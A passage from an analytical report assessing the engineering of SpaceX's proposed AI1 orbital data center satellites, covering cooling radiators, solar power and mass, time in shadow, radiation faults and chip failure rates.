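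According to Tokos, some scientists have calculated a much larger figure, 2.15 million square feet of radiators for one orbital data center. Tokos doesn't give the facility's power, which is needed to judge whether the cooling is practical. The area converts to almost exactly 200,000 square meters, so it probably began as a round metric number. A panel that radiates from one face at 40 °C sheds about 0.49 kW per square meter, which would put the facility at 98 MW. A 100 MW site is therefore a plausible origin for the figure, though there is little evidence for it.

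The same area would serve 33 MW at the space station's rate and about 270 MW at the June design's peak rate. These figures are all for a large site, and a single AI1 needs only about 1/1,800 of that area.

### Forethought's case that cooling is manageable

Forethought's analysis is the most favorable of the detailed ones. It concludes that cooling is "unlikely to be a major bottleneck", and it rests on these assumptions:

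- The panels are flat sheets of carbon-fiber composite, 1 to 1.5 mm thick, with fresh white paint, and they radiate from both faces.
- They run at 20 °C in the cautious case and 40 °C in the favorable one, where they reject 633 and 866 watts per square meter.
- Pumps, pipes and fluid add half as much weight again.

Under those assumptions, a complete cooling system removes about 175 watts of heat per kilogram in the cautious case and 360 in the favorable one, compared with about 13 for the space station's. Cooling hardware then makes up 2% to 5% of the cost of an orbital data center. Forethought says this is less than the cost of cooling a ground data center over a comparable period.

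Forethought's heat balance contains two mistakes. It applies the paint's 9% absorption to the Earth's infrared as well as to sunlight, although paint that emits infrared at 92% of the ideal rate also absorbs about 92% of the infrared that reaches it. It also counts the Earth's heat on only one face. Correcting both mistakes lowers the 40 °C figure from 866 to about 755 watts. But Forethought also assumes that the Sun always shines squarely on the panel, and turning the panel edge-on raises the figure to about 878. These changes roughly cancel, so the conclusion still holds.

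A more serious weakness is that nobody has flown radiators like these at the required scale. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built and tested carbon-composite panels on the ground, and Forethought infers from the results that a full system might reject about 90 watts of heat per kilogram. That is seven times the figure for the station's radiators, but only half of what Forethought assumes in its cautious case.

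Forethought also estimates the cost of cooling if radiators are worse than expected. If SpaceX had to use 1990s radiator technology and pay $250 per kilogram for launch, cooling would add over $8 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $3 billion on the ground. At $100 per kilogram, the same radiators would add only $3.5 billion.

AI1's radiators would have to shed more heat per square meter than those in either of Forethought's two cases. At 866 watts per square meter, a 120 kW satellite would need about 139 square meters of panel, a quarter more than SpaceX gave it in June. SpaceX seems to have chosen smaller, hotter radiators, which saves weight but leaves less temperature margin for the chips. The radiators can't run much hotter. NASA is developing radiators for nuclear-powered spacecraft that would run at 450 to 550 K, but today's AI chips would stop working well below those temperatures.

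### Pumps, leaks and punctures

The area formula models the radiator as a surface at a uniform temperature. A real radiator has pipes, pumps and folding panels that must work for years without a repair crew, and the critics' better arguments are about this hardware.

Powering the pumps isn't much of a problem. Forethought estimates that Google and Meta spend 7% to 10% of their data centers' electricity on cooling. SpaceX claims to use about a tenth of that, which would be about 1%, or roughly a kilowatt for AI1. Water would have to flow at about two liters per second to carry 120 kW while warming by 15 degrees. Pumping it through pipes with a pressure drop of two atmospheres takes less than a kilowatt, so SpaceX's claim looks right.

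Reliability is a harder problem. Most satellites move heat with heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, without a pump. SpaceWar reports that SpaceX proposed heat pipes for its data center satellites in its filing. The June design uses pumped loops instead, presumably because it is difficult to move this much heat across many meters of folding panel with heat pipes.

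Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, said in a news report reposted by the blogger paserbyp that pumped cooling is rare outside human spaceflight because of its mass and power needs. He called such systems "important points of failure" and expects AI1 to fail more often than Starlink satellites.

The space station's record supports him. In 2010 one of its two external ammonia pumps failed, the crew had to shut down equipment, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. AI1 will have no astronauts to make repairs, so SpaceX plans to use more than one pumping loop in case one fails. How much this helps depends on how the loops connect to the radiator panels, which the company hasn't published. If every loop runs through every panel, the satellite can lose a loop and keep its full radiating area. If each loop has its own panels, losing one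 of two loops would halve the area, and the chips would have to run at about half power to stay at the same temperature.

The radiators also have to fold up for launch, so the liquid must cross the hinges through flexible hoses or rotating joints. Those joints have to survive the shaking of launch, open on the first attempt and hold pressure for years. In the tilted orbits that make up half of SpaceX's March layout, the satellites would pass in and out of the Earth's shadow about fifteen times a day, and the repeated cooling and warming would stress every joint.

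Small pieces of debris and micrometeoroids, which are natural grains of rock moving at many kilometers per second, can puncture the coolant tubes. In December 2022 a Soyuz capsule docked at the space station lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide in its external radiator, and the Russian space agency blamed a micrometeoroid. SpaceX says AI1's radiators have shielding against such strikes. By Forethought's count, Starlink has had no confirmed failure from a debris strike in roughly 27,000 satellite-years. That record is encouraging but doesn't transfer well to AI1's radiators, because a pinhole in a coolant tube can empty the loop, whereas one in a solar panel only slightly reduces its power.

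SpaceX hasn't named the coolant. Lewis expects ammonia, which the station uses, because it stays liquid at low temperatures, and TechSpot also considers it more likely than water. The choice matters most when the chips are idle, because without their heat an AI1 panel edge-on to the Sun would settle at about −87 °C, below even ammonia's freezing point of −78 °C. The satellite could avoid this by keeping some chips busy, running heaters or turning the panels toward the Sun. At 57 °C, ammonia needs about 24 times normal atmospheric pressure to stay liquid, and high pressure makes any leak worse. Lewis adds that ammonia is toxic, which could be a concern when satellites burn up on re-entry.

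Finally, the radiators' white coating wears. Tokos notes that ultraviolet light can degrade radiators in space, and as the paint darkens, it absorbs more sunlight. If the share absorbed rose from 9% to 30%, panels shedding 120 kW in full sunlight would warm from 65 °C to 84 °C, which would be very bad for the chips. Panels kept edge-on to the Sun would warm only from 57 °C to 60 °C with the same wear. Precise pointing can therefore largely solve the problem, as long as the satellite can always hold that orientation.

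### How far Starlink experience goes

Musk has mostly answered the thermal critics by pointing to SpaceX's record. In March he cited the Starlink fleet and told SpaceNews it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", according to Tom's Hardware. In June he said AI1 needed no "magic" that doesn't already exist. TechSpot reports that AI1 borrows heavily from Starlink V3, SpaceX's next-generation internet satellite, including its thermal-management systems.

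The obvious objection is that a Starlink satellite handles far less power than AI1 would. Forethought lists the solar array of Starlink's V3 satellite at about 50 kW, so the June version of AI1 has three times as much power and the August version about four times. The satellites Musk cited in March were earlier and smaller than V3, which is the most powerful Starlink design. Part of a Starlink satellite's power also leaves as radio signals, and the electronics that produce its heat are spread around the spacecraft, whereas AI1 would concentrate nearly all of its heat in one rack.

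SpaceX has experience with pumped coolant from its Dragon capsules, which carry liquid loops and external radiators. But Dragon's loops handle a much smaller load, and the capsules come back to Earth, where technicians can inspect them. The Starlink fleet is good evidence that SpaceX can build thermal hardware cheaply and in large numbers, but the company has no flight record yet with a pumped system that has to shed more than 100 kW for years without repair. The prototypes planned for early 2027 would be its first chance to get that record.

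## Solar power and the weight of the satellite

SpaceX claims that AI1 would have 70 kW of power per ton of satellite, which may be the most ambitious number in the June design. If the claim covers the whole satellite, AI1 weighs at most about 2.1 tons. A comparable rack of AI computers on the ground weighs about 1.4 tons without solar panels, radiators or thrusters.

### What the 70 kW per ton covers

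SpaceX's web page lists the figure as "vehicle efficiency", directly below the compute payload. A vehicle normally means the whole satellite, so the figure most naturally means computing power divided by total mass. Its value of 70 watts per kilogram also suggests this. Light solar arrays already do better than that, so SpaceX would have little reason to advertise the figure if it described only the array.

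The ratio allows a mass of 2.14 tons at peak power or 1.71 tons at average power. The higher mass is easier to achieve, so it is the fairer test of the claim. If the same ratio applied to the August version, which has a 250 kW peak, it would weigh about 3.6 tons.

### The size of the array

Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter above the atmosphere. Quartz reported that SpaceX, in the June video, put the array's output at 250 watts per square meter, or about 18% of that sunlight. This is believable because good silicon cells convert well over 20%, and an array loses some of that to heat, wiring and gaps between the cells. The multilayer cells on many expensive spacecraft convert about 30%, so they would allow a smaller array, but they cost far more.

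A 150 kW array needs 600 square meters of panel at 250 watts per square meter. A rectangle with AI1's span and height would cover 1,400 square meters, so the array fits the published dimensions. The August version's 210 kW array would need about 840 square meters at the same power density.

The array's weight is harder to judge. The space station's original solar wings produce roughly 28 watts per kilogram, and the roll-out arrays that NASA began adding in 2021 produce about 60. The lightest fan-shaped arrays on smaller spacecraft reach perhaps 100 to 150. SpaceX gives a higher watts-per-kilogram figure for the whole of AI1, including its computers and radiators, than the station's newest arrays achieve on their own.

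SpaceX's own satellites are a closer comparison. TechSpot reports that the design of AI1's solar arrays draws on Starlink V3, whose array produces about 50 kW according to Forethought. A V3 satellite weighs roughly two tons by most estimates, so it generates about 25 kW per ton. AI1 would need almost three times that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI1, because a Starlink satellite carries heavy antennas and enough batteries to work through the night side of every orbit. But AI1 has to carry a rack of computers and a large radiator instead.

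### A rough mass budget

Nvidia's GB200 rack, which preceded the GB300 and has the same basic layout, weighs about 1.36 tons. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that 1,000 AI processors could need more than 16 tons of hardware, or about 1.2 tons for the 72 in one rack. That estimate probably covers only the servers, since Nvidia's older eight-processor machines weigh about 130 kg each, or also about 16 tons per thousand processors.

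A complete ground rack would therefore make up almost two-thirds of AI1's mass. SpaceX wouldn't have to launch all of it, because a satellite doesn't need the steel frame that supports the rack under gravity or the heavy units that convert alternating current from the grid. Musk described the payload as an "optimized" Nvidia computer, which could include removing such parts.

The first column of figures below is one way to reach 2.14 tons. The second uses hardware that somebody has already built or tested.

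**A rough mass budget for AI1 (estimates; SpaceX has not published one)**

| Part | Meets the claim | Existing hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 600 kg | 1,400 kg | Stripped-down boards; a full ground rack |
| Solar array, 150 kW | 750 kg | 1,200 kg | 200 W per kg; 125 W per kg |
| Radiators, pumps, coolant | 330 kg | 1,330 kg | Forethought's designs; NASA's tested panels |
| Structure, lasers, electronics | 300 kg | 500 kg | Assumed |
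| Propulsion and propellant | 80 kg | 100 kg | Argon thrusters |
| Batteries | 80 kg | 80 kg | About 12 kWh |
| **Total** | **2,140 kg** | **4,610 kg** | |
| **Specific power at peak** | **70 kW per ton** | **33 kW per ton** | |

If AI1's 110 square meters of radiator weighed as much per square meter as Forethought's two designs, the cooling system would weigh about 265 to 400 kg. The table uses the midpoint of that range. NASA's ground tests imply only about 90 watts of heat per kilogram, which gives 1,330 kg for an average load of 120 kW. At the space station's 13 watts per kilogram, the cooling system alone would weigh more than nine tons.

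Propulsion adds little to the satellite's weight. SpaceX's argon thrusters expel gas at about 25 km per second, so a two-ton satellite would need about 35 kg of argon to change its speed by 400 meters per second. That should cover the climb to about 600 km, several years of small corrections and the descent.

With existing hardware, AI1 would produce 33 kW per ton, not far above Starlink V3. To reach 70 kW per ton, SpaceX has to cut the satellite's weight by more than half, with the largest savings coming from the radiators and computers. Missing the weight target for one part would make the design worse but wouldn't ruin it. If everything else were on target, the satellite would weigh about 3.1 tons and reach 48 kW per ton with NASA's tested radiators, or reach 51 kW per ton with a full ground computer rack.

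The claim therefore looks possible but optimistic, and the weight seems likely to grow. The table's first column leaves no weight for radiation shielding around the chips. A 70-meter structure also has to be stiff enough not to flap when the satellite turns, and stiffness usually adds weight. A heavier AI1 could still work, but SpaceX would fit fewer on each rocket.

### Which orbits stay in sunlight

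The budget includes only a small battery, which can run the pumps and control electronics in the dark but not the AI chips. Whether that is enough depends on the orbit.

In its prospectus, SpaceX says that a sun-synchronous orbit allows "consistent solar energy capture", but that capture isn't necessarily continuous. A satellite in such an orbit passes over each place at the same local solar time every day, which can be any hour. If it crosses the equator at noon and midnight, it passes behind the Earth on every orbit and spends about a third of its time in shadow.

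SpaceX needs orbits that cross the equator near dawn and dusk, which keeps the satellite close to the line between day and night. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) shows AI1 in this kind of orbit. The layout SpaceX gave the FCC in March doesn't list crossing times, but it puts all the satellites in each sun-synchronous shell into a single ring, which is consistent with a plan to keep them over that line.

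Even these orbits are not always in sunlight. The Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4 degrees, and a sun-synchronous orbit at 600 km is tilted about 8 degrees away from the poles. Around one solstice the two angles add up, so the orbit is tilted about 31 degrees away from facing the Sun squarely and its far side passes through the Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids the shadow all year only at about 1,400 km or higher, and the FCC's approval only covers altitudes up to 1,002 km.

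**Time in shadow and the energy needed to keep 120 kW running (calculated)**

| Orbit | Longest shadow per orbit | Stored energy needed | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk, 600 km | 21 minutes | 41 kWh | About 13 weeks a year |
| Dawn-dusk, 985 km | 13 minutes | 26 kWh | About 8 weeks a year |
| Noon-midnight, 725 km | 35 minutes | 70 kWh | Every orbit, all year |
| Tilted 30 degrees, 700 km | 35 minutes | 71 kWh | Every orbit, all year |

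Over a full year, a dawn-dusk satellite would be in sunlight about 96% of the time at 600 km and 98% near 1,000 km, so SpaceX's claim of "continuous solar power" is a slight exaggeration. The simplest solution is probably to pause the chips each time the satellite passes through shadow, which happens briefly during a few weeks of the year. This would reduce the year's computing by 2% to 4% and avoid a few hundred kilograms of batteries.

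### The half of the fleet that would lose the Sun

Shadow is a much bigger problem for the satellites in tilted orbits, which make up half of the March layout. At 700 km, they spend about 24 to 35 minutes of each 99-minute orbit in shadow, depending on the season.

The satellite could carry enough batteries to run the chips while it is in Earth's shadow. The longest pass through the shadow takes about 71 kWh, roughly what a long-range electric car stores. A battery that size wouldn't last, though, because the satellite would drain and recharge it about 5,300 times a year. Designers of low-orbit satellites usually protect the cells by using only a fraction of their capacity on each pass. If SpaceX used 40%, it would need about 180 kWh of batteries, which would weigh 1.2 tons at 150 watt-hours per kilogram.

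The array would also have to be larger, since it would need to run the computers and recharge the batteries during the sunlit part of the orbit. With a 10% loss in the batteries, that would take about 194 kW of panels, or nearly 780 square meters. AI1's 150 kW array could sustain only about 93 kW when the shadows are longest and 111 kW in the best season. The batteries and extra panels would raise the satellite's weight from 2.1 tons to about 3.5 tons.

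Shutting the chips down in the dark instead adds no weight but loses between 24% and 36% of the computing, depending on the season. Averaged over the year, the satellite that shuts down runs about 38 kW per ton launched, and the one with batteries about 34 kW. Shutting down is therefore slightly better if launch weight is the tighter limit. It is much worse if the supply of chips is the tighter limit, because the most expensive parts of the satellite would sit idle for about a third of their lives. With chips as scarce as they were in 2026, batteries look like the better choice.

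Tilted orbits do have advantages. SpaceX's Texas launch site is at 26 degrees north, so a rocket heading for a 30-degree orbit gets a push of about 0.4 km per second from the Earth's rotation, while one heading for a sun-synchronous orbit gets none. Another likely reason for using tilted orbits is the limited room in sun-synchronous ones. Only one ring at each altitude can follow the line between day and night, and the March layout already spaces the satellites in each ring about 4 km apart.

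The shadow objection is therefore weak against AI1 in the dawn-dusk orbit SpaceX describes, but strong against launching a million copies of the same design. SpaceX may not intend to do that. It told the FCC that its hardware would vary by altitude, so the half of the satellites in tilted orbits could be heavier, with larger panels and batteries. SpaceX hasn't shown such a design, and the 70 kW per ton claim shouldn't be applied to it.

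### Why the altitudes differ

The June video put AI1 at about 600 km, while the March layout started at 686 km. The FCC's order explains most of the difference. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the order covers six altitude bands, two entirely below 600 km and four starting at 686 km or higher. The March layout had only four groups of orbits, all at 686 km or higher, so SpaceX seems to have added the two low bands later. An AI1 at "about 600 km" would presumably fly near the top of those low bands.

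The lower bands suit a first generation of satellites. In its March filing, SpaceX told the FCC that it would first "deploy satellites at low altitudes" so that any faults common to the design would show up there. It also said it had not yet chosen its operating altitudes. Notebookcheck gives another reason for 600 km: staying above the next generation of Starlink satellites. But nearly all of the planned fleet would fly higher than that, so the June figure is probably AI1's starting altitude rather than the eventual altitude of most of Starmind.

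The difference in altitude has little effect on power. A dawn-dusk satellite would spend up to 18 minutes of each orbit in shadow at 725 km, compared with 21 minutes at 600 km.

### The gap between average and peak power

SpaceX has given no technical reason why AI1 would average 120 kW when it can reach 150 kW. Musk said only that the two numbers seemed a reasonable place to start.

Cooling is a more likely reason than shadow for the gap between the satellite's 150 kW peak and its 120 kW average. The radiators have little margin at 120 kW and would run too hot at a steady 150 kW. AI chips also draw uneven amounts of power as their work changes, so any computer's average falls below its peak. Shadow doesn't explain the gap because it would lower a 150 kW average only to about 144 kW in a dawn-dusk orbit, while in a tilted orbit the June array couldn't sustain even 120 kW.

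The array also needs spare capacity, because pumps, lasers and thrusters use electricity and radiation gradually damages solar cells. Spacecraft designers often assume that silicon panels in low orbits lose 2% to 4% of their output each year. At 3.75%, a 150 kW array would produce about 124 kW after five years, so the 120 kW average may be roughly what SpaceX expects from an old satellite. That would be sensible, but AI1 could then reach its peak on solar power alone only when it is new.

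In the August version, the peak is 250 kW and the array produces 210 kW, so even a new satellite would have to draw the other 40 kW from storage. A five-minute burst would take a little over 3 kWh, which the small battery in the mass budget could supply. An hour at peak would take at least 40 kWh.

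## Hardware failure without repair

Something breaks nearly every day in a large AI data center on the ground. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, unplanned problems stopped the job 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day. Technicians swap the bad parts, and operators replace the servers every three to five years.

AI1 will have no technicians to repair it. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that computers in orbit "will not be easily repaired or upgraded" and that a failed component could cause "permanent capacity loss". A satellite can lose some chips and keep earning money with the rest, so this doesn't make the plan unworkable. The damage depends mostly on how often chips fail and how much other equipment each failure disables.

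### How radiation damages chips

Some failures in orbit have causes that are rare on the ground. Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, an interview with Starcloud's Philip Johnston, lists radiation and heat as the two hardest problems for a data center in space. At AI1's altitude, the radiation is mostly fast protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field, plus cosmic rays from outside the solar system.

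A single particle of radiation can disrupt or damage a chip by leaving a trail of electric charge as it passes through. Engineers call this a single-event effect. The charge may flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, which corrupts the data, or it may upset the control circuits and crash the machine until it is restarted. In a latch-up, the charge opens an unintended path between the power supply and ground, and the surge of current can burn out the chip unless a protective circuit quickly cuts the power.

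Radiation also damages chips slowly. Over months and years, charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers, the transistors leak more current, and eventually the chip stops working. Engineers measure this accumulated dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material.

Designers have four main defenses:

- **Shielding** reduces the accumulated dose. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a box of it around a full-size ground rack would weigh about 240 kg. That would lower AI1 from 70 to about 63 kW per ton in the optimistic mass budget, though the satellite's own structure could do part of the job. Shielding is much less use against single-event errors, because the fastest particles go straight through it.
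- **Error correction** stores extra bits with the data, so that memory can repair one flipped bit and usually detect two. It protects stored numbers better than it protects the circuits that calculate with them.
- **Redundancy** means running several copies of a computation and taking the majority answer. With three copies, AI1's 120 kW of chips would do 40 kW of useful work.
- **Radiation-hardened chips** resist both kinds of damage, but they are expensive and several generations behind ordinary ones. Van Berkel reports that Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two commercial chips, and concludes that hardening "is not an option" for affordable AI computing in orbit.

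SpaceX can protect different parts of the satellite in different ways. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends deciding function by function which parts need hardened hardware and which can use ordinary chips with error checks around them. Carrying three copies of a small flight computer adds little cost, but doing the same with a 72-chip rack would make the business unviable.

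### Google's proton test

The best public evidence comes from Google's Project Suncatcher. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) published what they describe as the first radiation test of a high-performance AI chip in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They exposed a Trillium chip, an AI processor Google designs for its own use, and its host server to a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran memory tests, calculation tests and a working AI model while the beam was on. The beam delivered 1,000 rads a minute at full strength.

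Google calculated that a chip behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum, in its proposed sun-synchronous orbit, would absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. In tests, the chip's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor, malfunctioned first, at 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. On one chip, everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, a century's dose in that orbit, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure.

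Accumulated dose therefore looks like a small problem for AI1 at about 600 km, slightly below the 650 km Google assumed. It could be a significant problem higher up, where most of Starmind would fly. The belt of trapped protons is denser there, and satellites in 30-degree orbits would often pass through the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the belt dips closest to the Earth. If the yearly dose were more than about 2.7 times Google's figure, memory could start to malfunction within five years. A dose that high seems quite possible near 1,000 km without thicker shielding.

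Single-event errors were much more common. The table below applies Google's rates to a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 host processors, the layout of the Nvidia machine SpaceX plans to use.

**Radiation faults in one AI1 rack (calculated from Google's test, at 150 rads a year)**

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Faults a year, one unit | Faults a year, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip gives a wrong result without warning | 17 rads | 8.8 | 635, nearly two a day |
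| AI chip detects a memory error it can't correct | 44 rads | 3.4 | 245, about two every three days |
| AI chip crashes | 5,000 rads | 0.03 | 2 |
| Host processor or its memory crashes | 212 rads | 0.7 | 25, about one every two weeks |

None of these faults is permanent, and they look tolerable for inference. A rack that answers ten requests a second handles 864,000 a day, and one or two silent errors would spoil very few of them. A flipped bit in the stored model is worse because it can affect every later answer, but the satellite can regularly check its copy of the model and reload it.

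Training is more sensitive than inference because each step builds on the last, so a single wrong number can spread through the model. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call the error rate "likely acceptable for inference" and say its effect on training needs more study. On the ground, Meta traced only six of its 419 stoppages to silent errors, though other silent errors may have gone unnoticed.

The errors also won't be spread evenly over time. Many will occur during the few minutes a satellite spends in the South Atlantic Anomaly, and solar storms can send bursts of particles into orbits that pass near the poles. *AI Infrastructure in Space* suggests that software should save its progress and check memory more often when the risk is high. SpaceX can predict each pass through the anomaly to the minute, so this precaution seems likely to add little overhead.

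It is harder to say how well the test applies to AI1's chips. A Rubin chip, the AI processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, nine times as much as Trillium, so particles have more memory to hit. Google also notes that chips became less sensitive to radiation as their features shrank, but that this trend doesn't hold beyond the 5-nanometer generation, and Rubin belongs to a newer one. Cosmic rays also include nuclei heavier than the protons used in the test. These nuclei, such as iron, deposit far more charge and may cause latch-up in a chip that never latches up under protons. Testing the Nvidia chips with heavy nuclei would resolve much of this uncertainty, but SpaceX hasn't published such a test.

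### Weak parts around the chip

Other parts may fail before the AI chip. In Google's test, the host processor and its memory crashed about 24 times as often per rad as the AI chip did.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) provides similar evidence from a much smaller device. The experimenters exposed a commercial programmable chip to protons while it ran an image-recognition model. The device lost availability and silently gave wrong outputs, while the program stayed alive and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. All nine recorded fault onsets occurred under a wide beam that also struck the memory and other parts of the board, and none occurred under a narrow beam centered on the chip. Nine events are too few for a reliable rate, and the device had no protection, but the result is a reason not to judge a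 computer's health by whether it is still running.

Storage can be a weak point too. Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran ordinary servers on the International Space Station from 2017 to 2019, and nine of their 20 solid-state drives failed, though the processors survived. AI1 will need to store its models, so SpaceX has to protect the drives or carry plenty of spares.

### AI chips in orbit so far

SpaceX said in its prospectus that nobody had "previously operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute", but Fortune (2026) notes that SpaceX itself launched a test satellite with an AI server from Starcloud in November 2025. The statement is fair only if it refers to commercial-scale computing.

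Starcloud's satellite carried an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centers on the ground. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, the chip had 100 times more computing power than anything previously operated in space. The following month, Starcloud used it to run Google's language model Gemma and to train a language model, both for the first time in orbit.

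Starcloud's flight shows that an ordinary AI chip can survive a launch and do useful work in space, but one chip is too small a sample to reveal much about failure rates. Even a full year without failure would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual failure rate as high as 95%. Starcloud also flew below 400 km, where there is less radiation than at AI1's altitude, and a single H100 draws up to 700 watts, compared with 120,000 for AI1.

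Google plans to launch two test satellites with the imaging company Planet by early 2027, about when SpaceX expects to fly its prototypes. A single AI1 prototype would carry 72 chips, so a year in orbit would produce more evidence about failure rates than all earlier flights combined. If two or three of the chips failed in that year, outsiders could at least rule out the most pessimistic estimates.

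### Failure rates on the ground and under the sea

The best available failure data come from data centers on the ground. Meta attributed 148 of the 419 stoppages in its Llama 3 training run to faulty AI chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 faults occurred among 16,384 chips in 54 days, a rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year.

The 9% figure is probably too high for permanent failures. A restart can clear some of these faults, and Meta's cluster was fairly new, so the count presumably includes defective chips that a longer test would have caught. Failure rates also vary a lot between sites. In a separate study, Meta's engineers counted about 2.4 failures a year per eight-chip server in one research cluster and 0.9 in another that used the same model of Nvidia chip.

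Microsoft's Project Natick tested running servers without anyone touching them. In 2018 the company sank a sealed steel cylinder with 855 test servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for just over two years. Six of the servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a matching group on land. That is about 0.3% a year under the sea and 2.8% on land, although the ratio is uncertain because the land group was small.

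Microsoft's engineers thought the servers did better because the cylinder held dry nitrogen, which doesn't corrode parts as oxygen and moisture do, and because nobody was there to bump into things. AI1 would have both advantages. The trial is therefore decent evidence that computers don't need constant human attention. But it lasted two years, well short of five, and used ordinary servers that drew about 0.3 kW each, with no AI chips. The cylinder also sat in cold, steady water, with no launch to survive and almost no radiation.

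If SpaceX pauses AI1's chips whenever a dawn-dusk satellite passes through the Earth's shadow, they will cool down and heat up again nearly 1,400 times a year, and far more often in the tilted orbits. Each cycle makes the materials in a circuit board expand and contract by different amounts, which slowly cracks solder joints. Using a little battery power to keep the chips warm in shadow would help, as would a larger battery to keep them running.

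It seems reasonable to expect 1% to 9% of AI1's chips to fail permanently each year. The rate could be as low as 1% if thorough testing and a sealed enclosure outweigh the effects of launch and radiation. The 9% figure comes from counting every chip fault in Meta's run as a permanent loss.

### Seventy-two chips over five years

Suppose that 3% of the working chips fail each year, independently of one another, and that a dead chip has no effect on the rest. After five years, about 62 of the satellite's 72 chips still work (72 × 0.97⁵). The satellite has lost 14% of its chips by the end of its life, and an average of about 7% are dead over that life.

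In Nvidia's rack, though, the chips sit in 18 trays of four, which share circuit boards, power and cooling. If one dead chip disables its tray, all four have to survive, so the exponent rises from 5 to 20 and only about 39 chips are still in use after five years. If any dead chip could disable the whole satellite, the exponent would be 360, and the average AI1 would last less than six months.

**AI chips still in use after five years, out of 72 (calculated)**

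| Chips that fail each year | Each fault disables one chip | Each fault disables a tray of four | Each fault disables the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 59 | 2.7% chance that the satellite still works |
| 3% | 62 | 39 | 1 chance in 58,000 |
| 9% | 45 | 11 | Practically none |

Containing faults matters more than most of the debate about chip reliability suggests. A satellite in which 3% of chips fail each year, but each failure can be isolated, keeps more chips working than one in which 1% fail and each failure disables a whole tray. SpaceX can design for containment, for example by giving each chip its own power switch and having the software work around failed chips.

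The satellite can't isolate every failure. The pumps, main power converters, switches that connect the trays, and steering serve the whole rack, and a coolant leak could end the mission even with 72 healthy chips. A satellite that loses its steering also becomes a hazard to other satellites. SpaceX's plan for duplicate pumping loops and propulsion is therefore at least as important as the quality of the chips.

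Many AI jobs divide a model among a power-of-two number of chips, so SpaceX might use 64 of the 72 chips and keep eight as spares. At a 3% failure rate, the spares would last about 4.4 years if each fault disabled one chip, but only about 17 months if each disabled a whole tray. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare capacity the simplest answer to failed chips, since technicians can't replace them in orbit. But idle spares would be an expensive use of scarce chips. Running all 72 and accepting a gradual decline looks better for any job that can adapt to fewer chips.

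A decline of a few percent a year in working hardware would be similar to the solar array's yearly loss of power. The two losses partly overlap, so adding them together overstates the problem.

### Old chips in a working satellite

Even chips that keep working become obsolete, and The Next Web suggests this may be the most underappreciated constraint on orbital computing. New chip designs arrive every two to three years, and every replacement in orbit needs a launch or a robotic mission. If the work a chip does per watt doubles every two years, a new satellite would do 5.7 times as much computing as a five-year-old one with the same power.

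Ground data centers age as well, but their owners can replace the racks and keep the building, grid connection and cooling. To upgrade the computers in orbit, SpaceX would also have to replace the solar array, radiators and thrusters. In the optimistic mass budget for AI1, computers account for 600 of 2,140 kg, so 72% of the mass launched for each upgrade would be supporting equipment.

On the other hand, an old satellite costs very little to run. On the ground, an operator with limited power has a strong reason to remove an old rack, because it takes up electricity and space that a better one could use. AI1's sunlight is free, and its power can't go to any other machine, so SpaceX could leave old chips on easier jobs for as long as the satellite lasts. Old chips are still in demand. In late 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said its Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model, were fully booked.

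SpaceX says in its prospectus that its satellites have an "inherently shorter" useful life than the computers they carry, so retiring a satellite may cut short the life of working computers. If so, obsolescence is a weaker objection, because the satellite would come down before its chips became worthless. But SpaceX would be throwing away chips that a ground operator could still use or sell, at a time when chips are the company's tightest constraint.

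### Testing, rerouting and replacement

In the February 2026 interview *Elon Musk*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk how SpaceX would service AI chips that fail in orbit. Musk said he didn't think "the servicing thing is an issue" because most problems appear early in a chip's life, and SpaceX can find the bad chips by running them on the ground first. He described the chips that pass as "quite reliable past a certain point".

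Musk is right about early failures, which are common in electronics, and SpaceX runs enough AI chips on the ground to know the pattern well. But launch comes after the test, and vibration can loosen a connector or crack a joint that was fine on the ground. Running a chip in Texas or Tennessee also won't reveal how it responds to cosmic rays. SpaceX concedes in the prospectus that testing "cannot fully replicate" the stresses of launch and space. Musk's answer makes the low end of the failure range more believable, but it doesn't address faults that only appear in orbit.

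When computers fail, SpaceX plans to use its Starlink software to move their work to other satellites. This should work well for inference, because any satellite with a copy of the model can answer a request. It helps much less when many satellites fail at once, as they might in a severe solar storm or because of a defect shared by a whole production run. In a fleet of identical satellites, a shared defect is probably the greater worry, and SpaceX's plan to start with small numbers at low altitudes is a sensible precaution against it.

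SpaceX has also cited Starlink's record. It told investors that two generations of Starlink satellites had averaged 99.9% uptime, and it told the FCC in March that it had more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience. But average uptime doesn't show how many satellites the company retired early.

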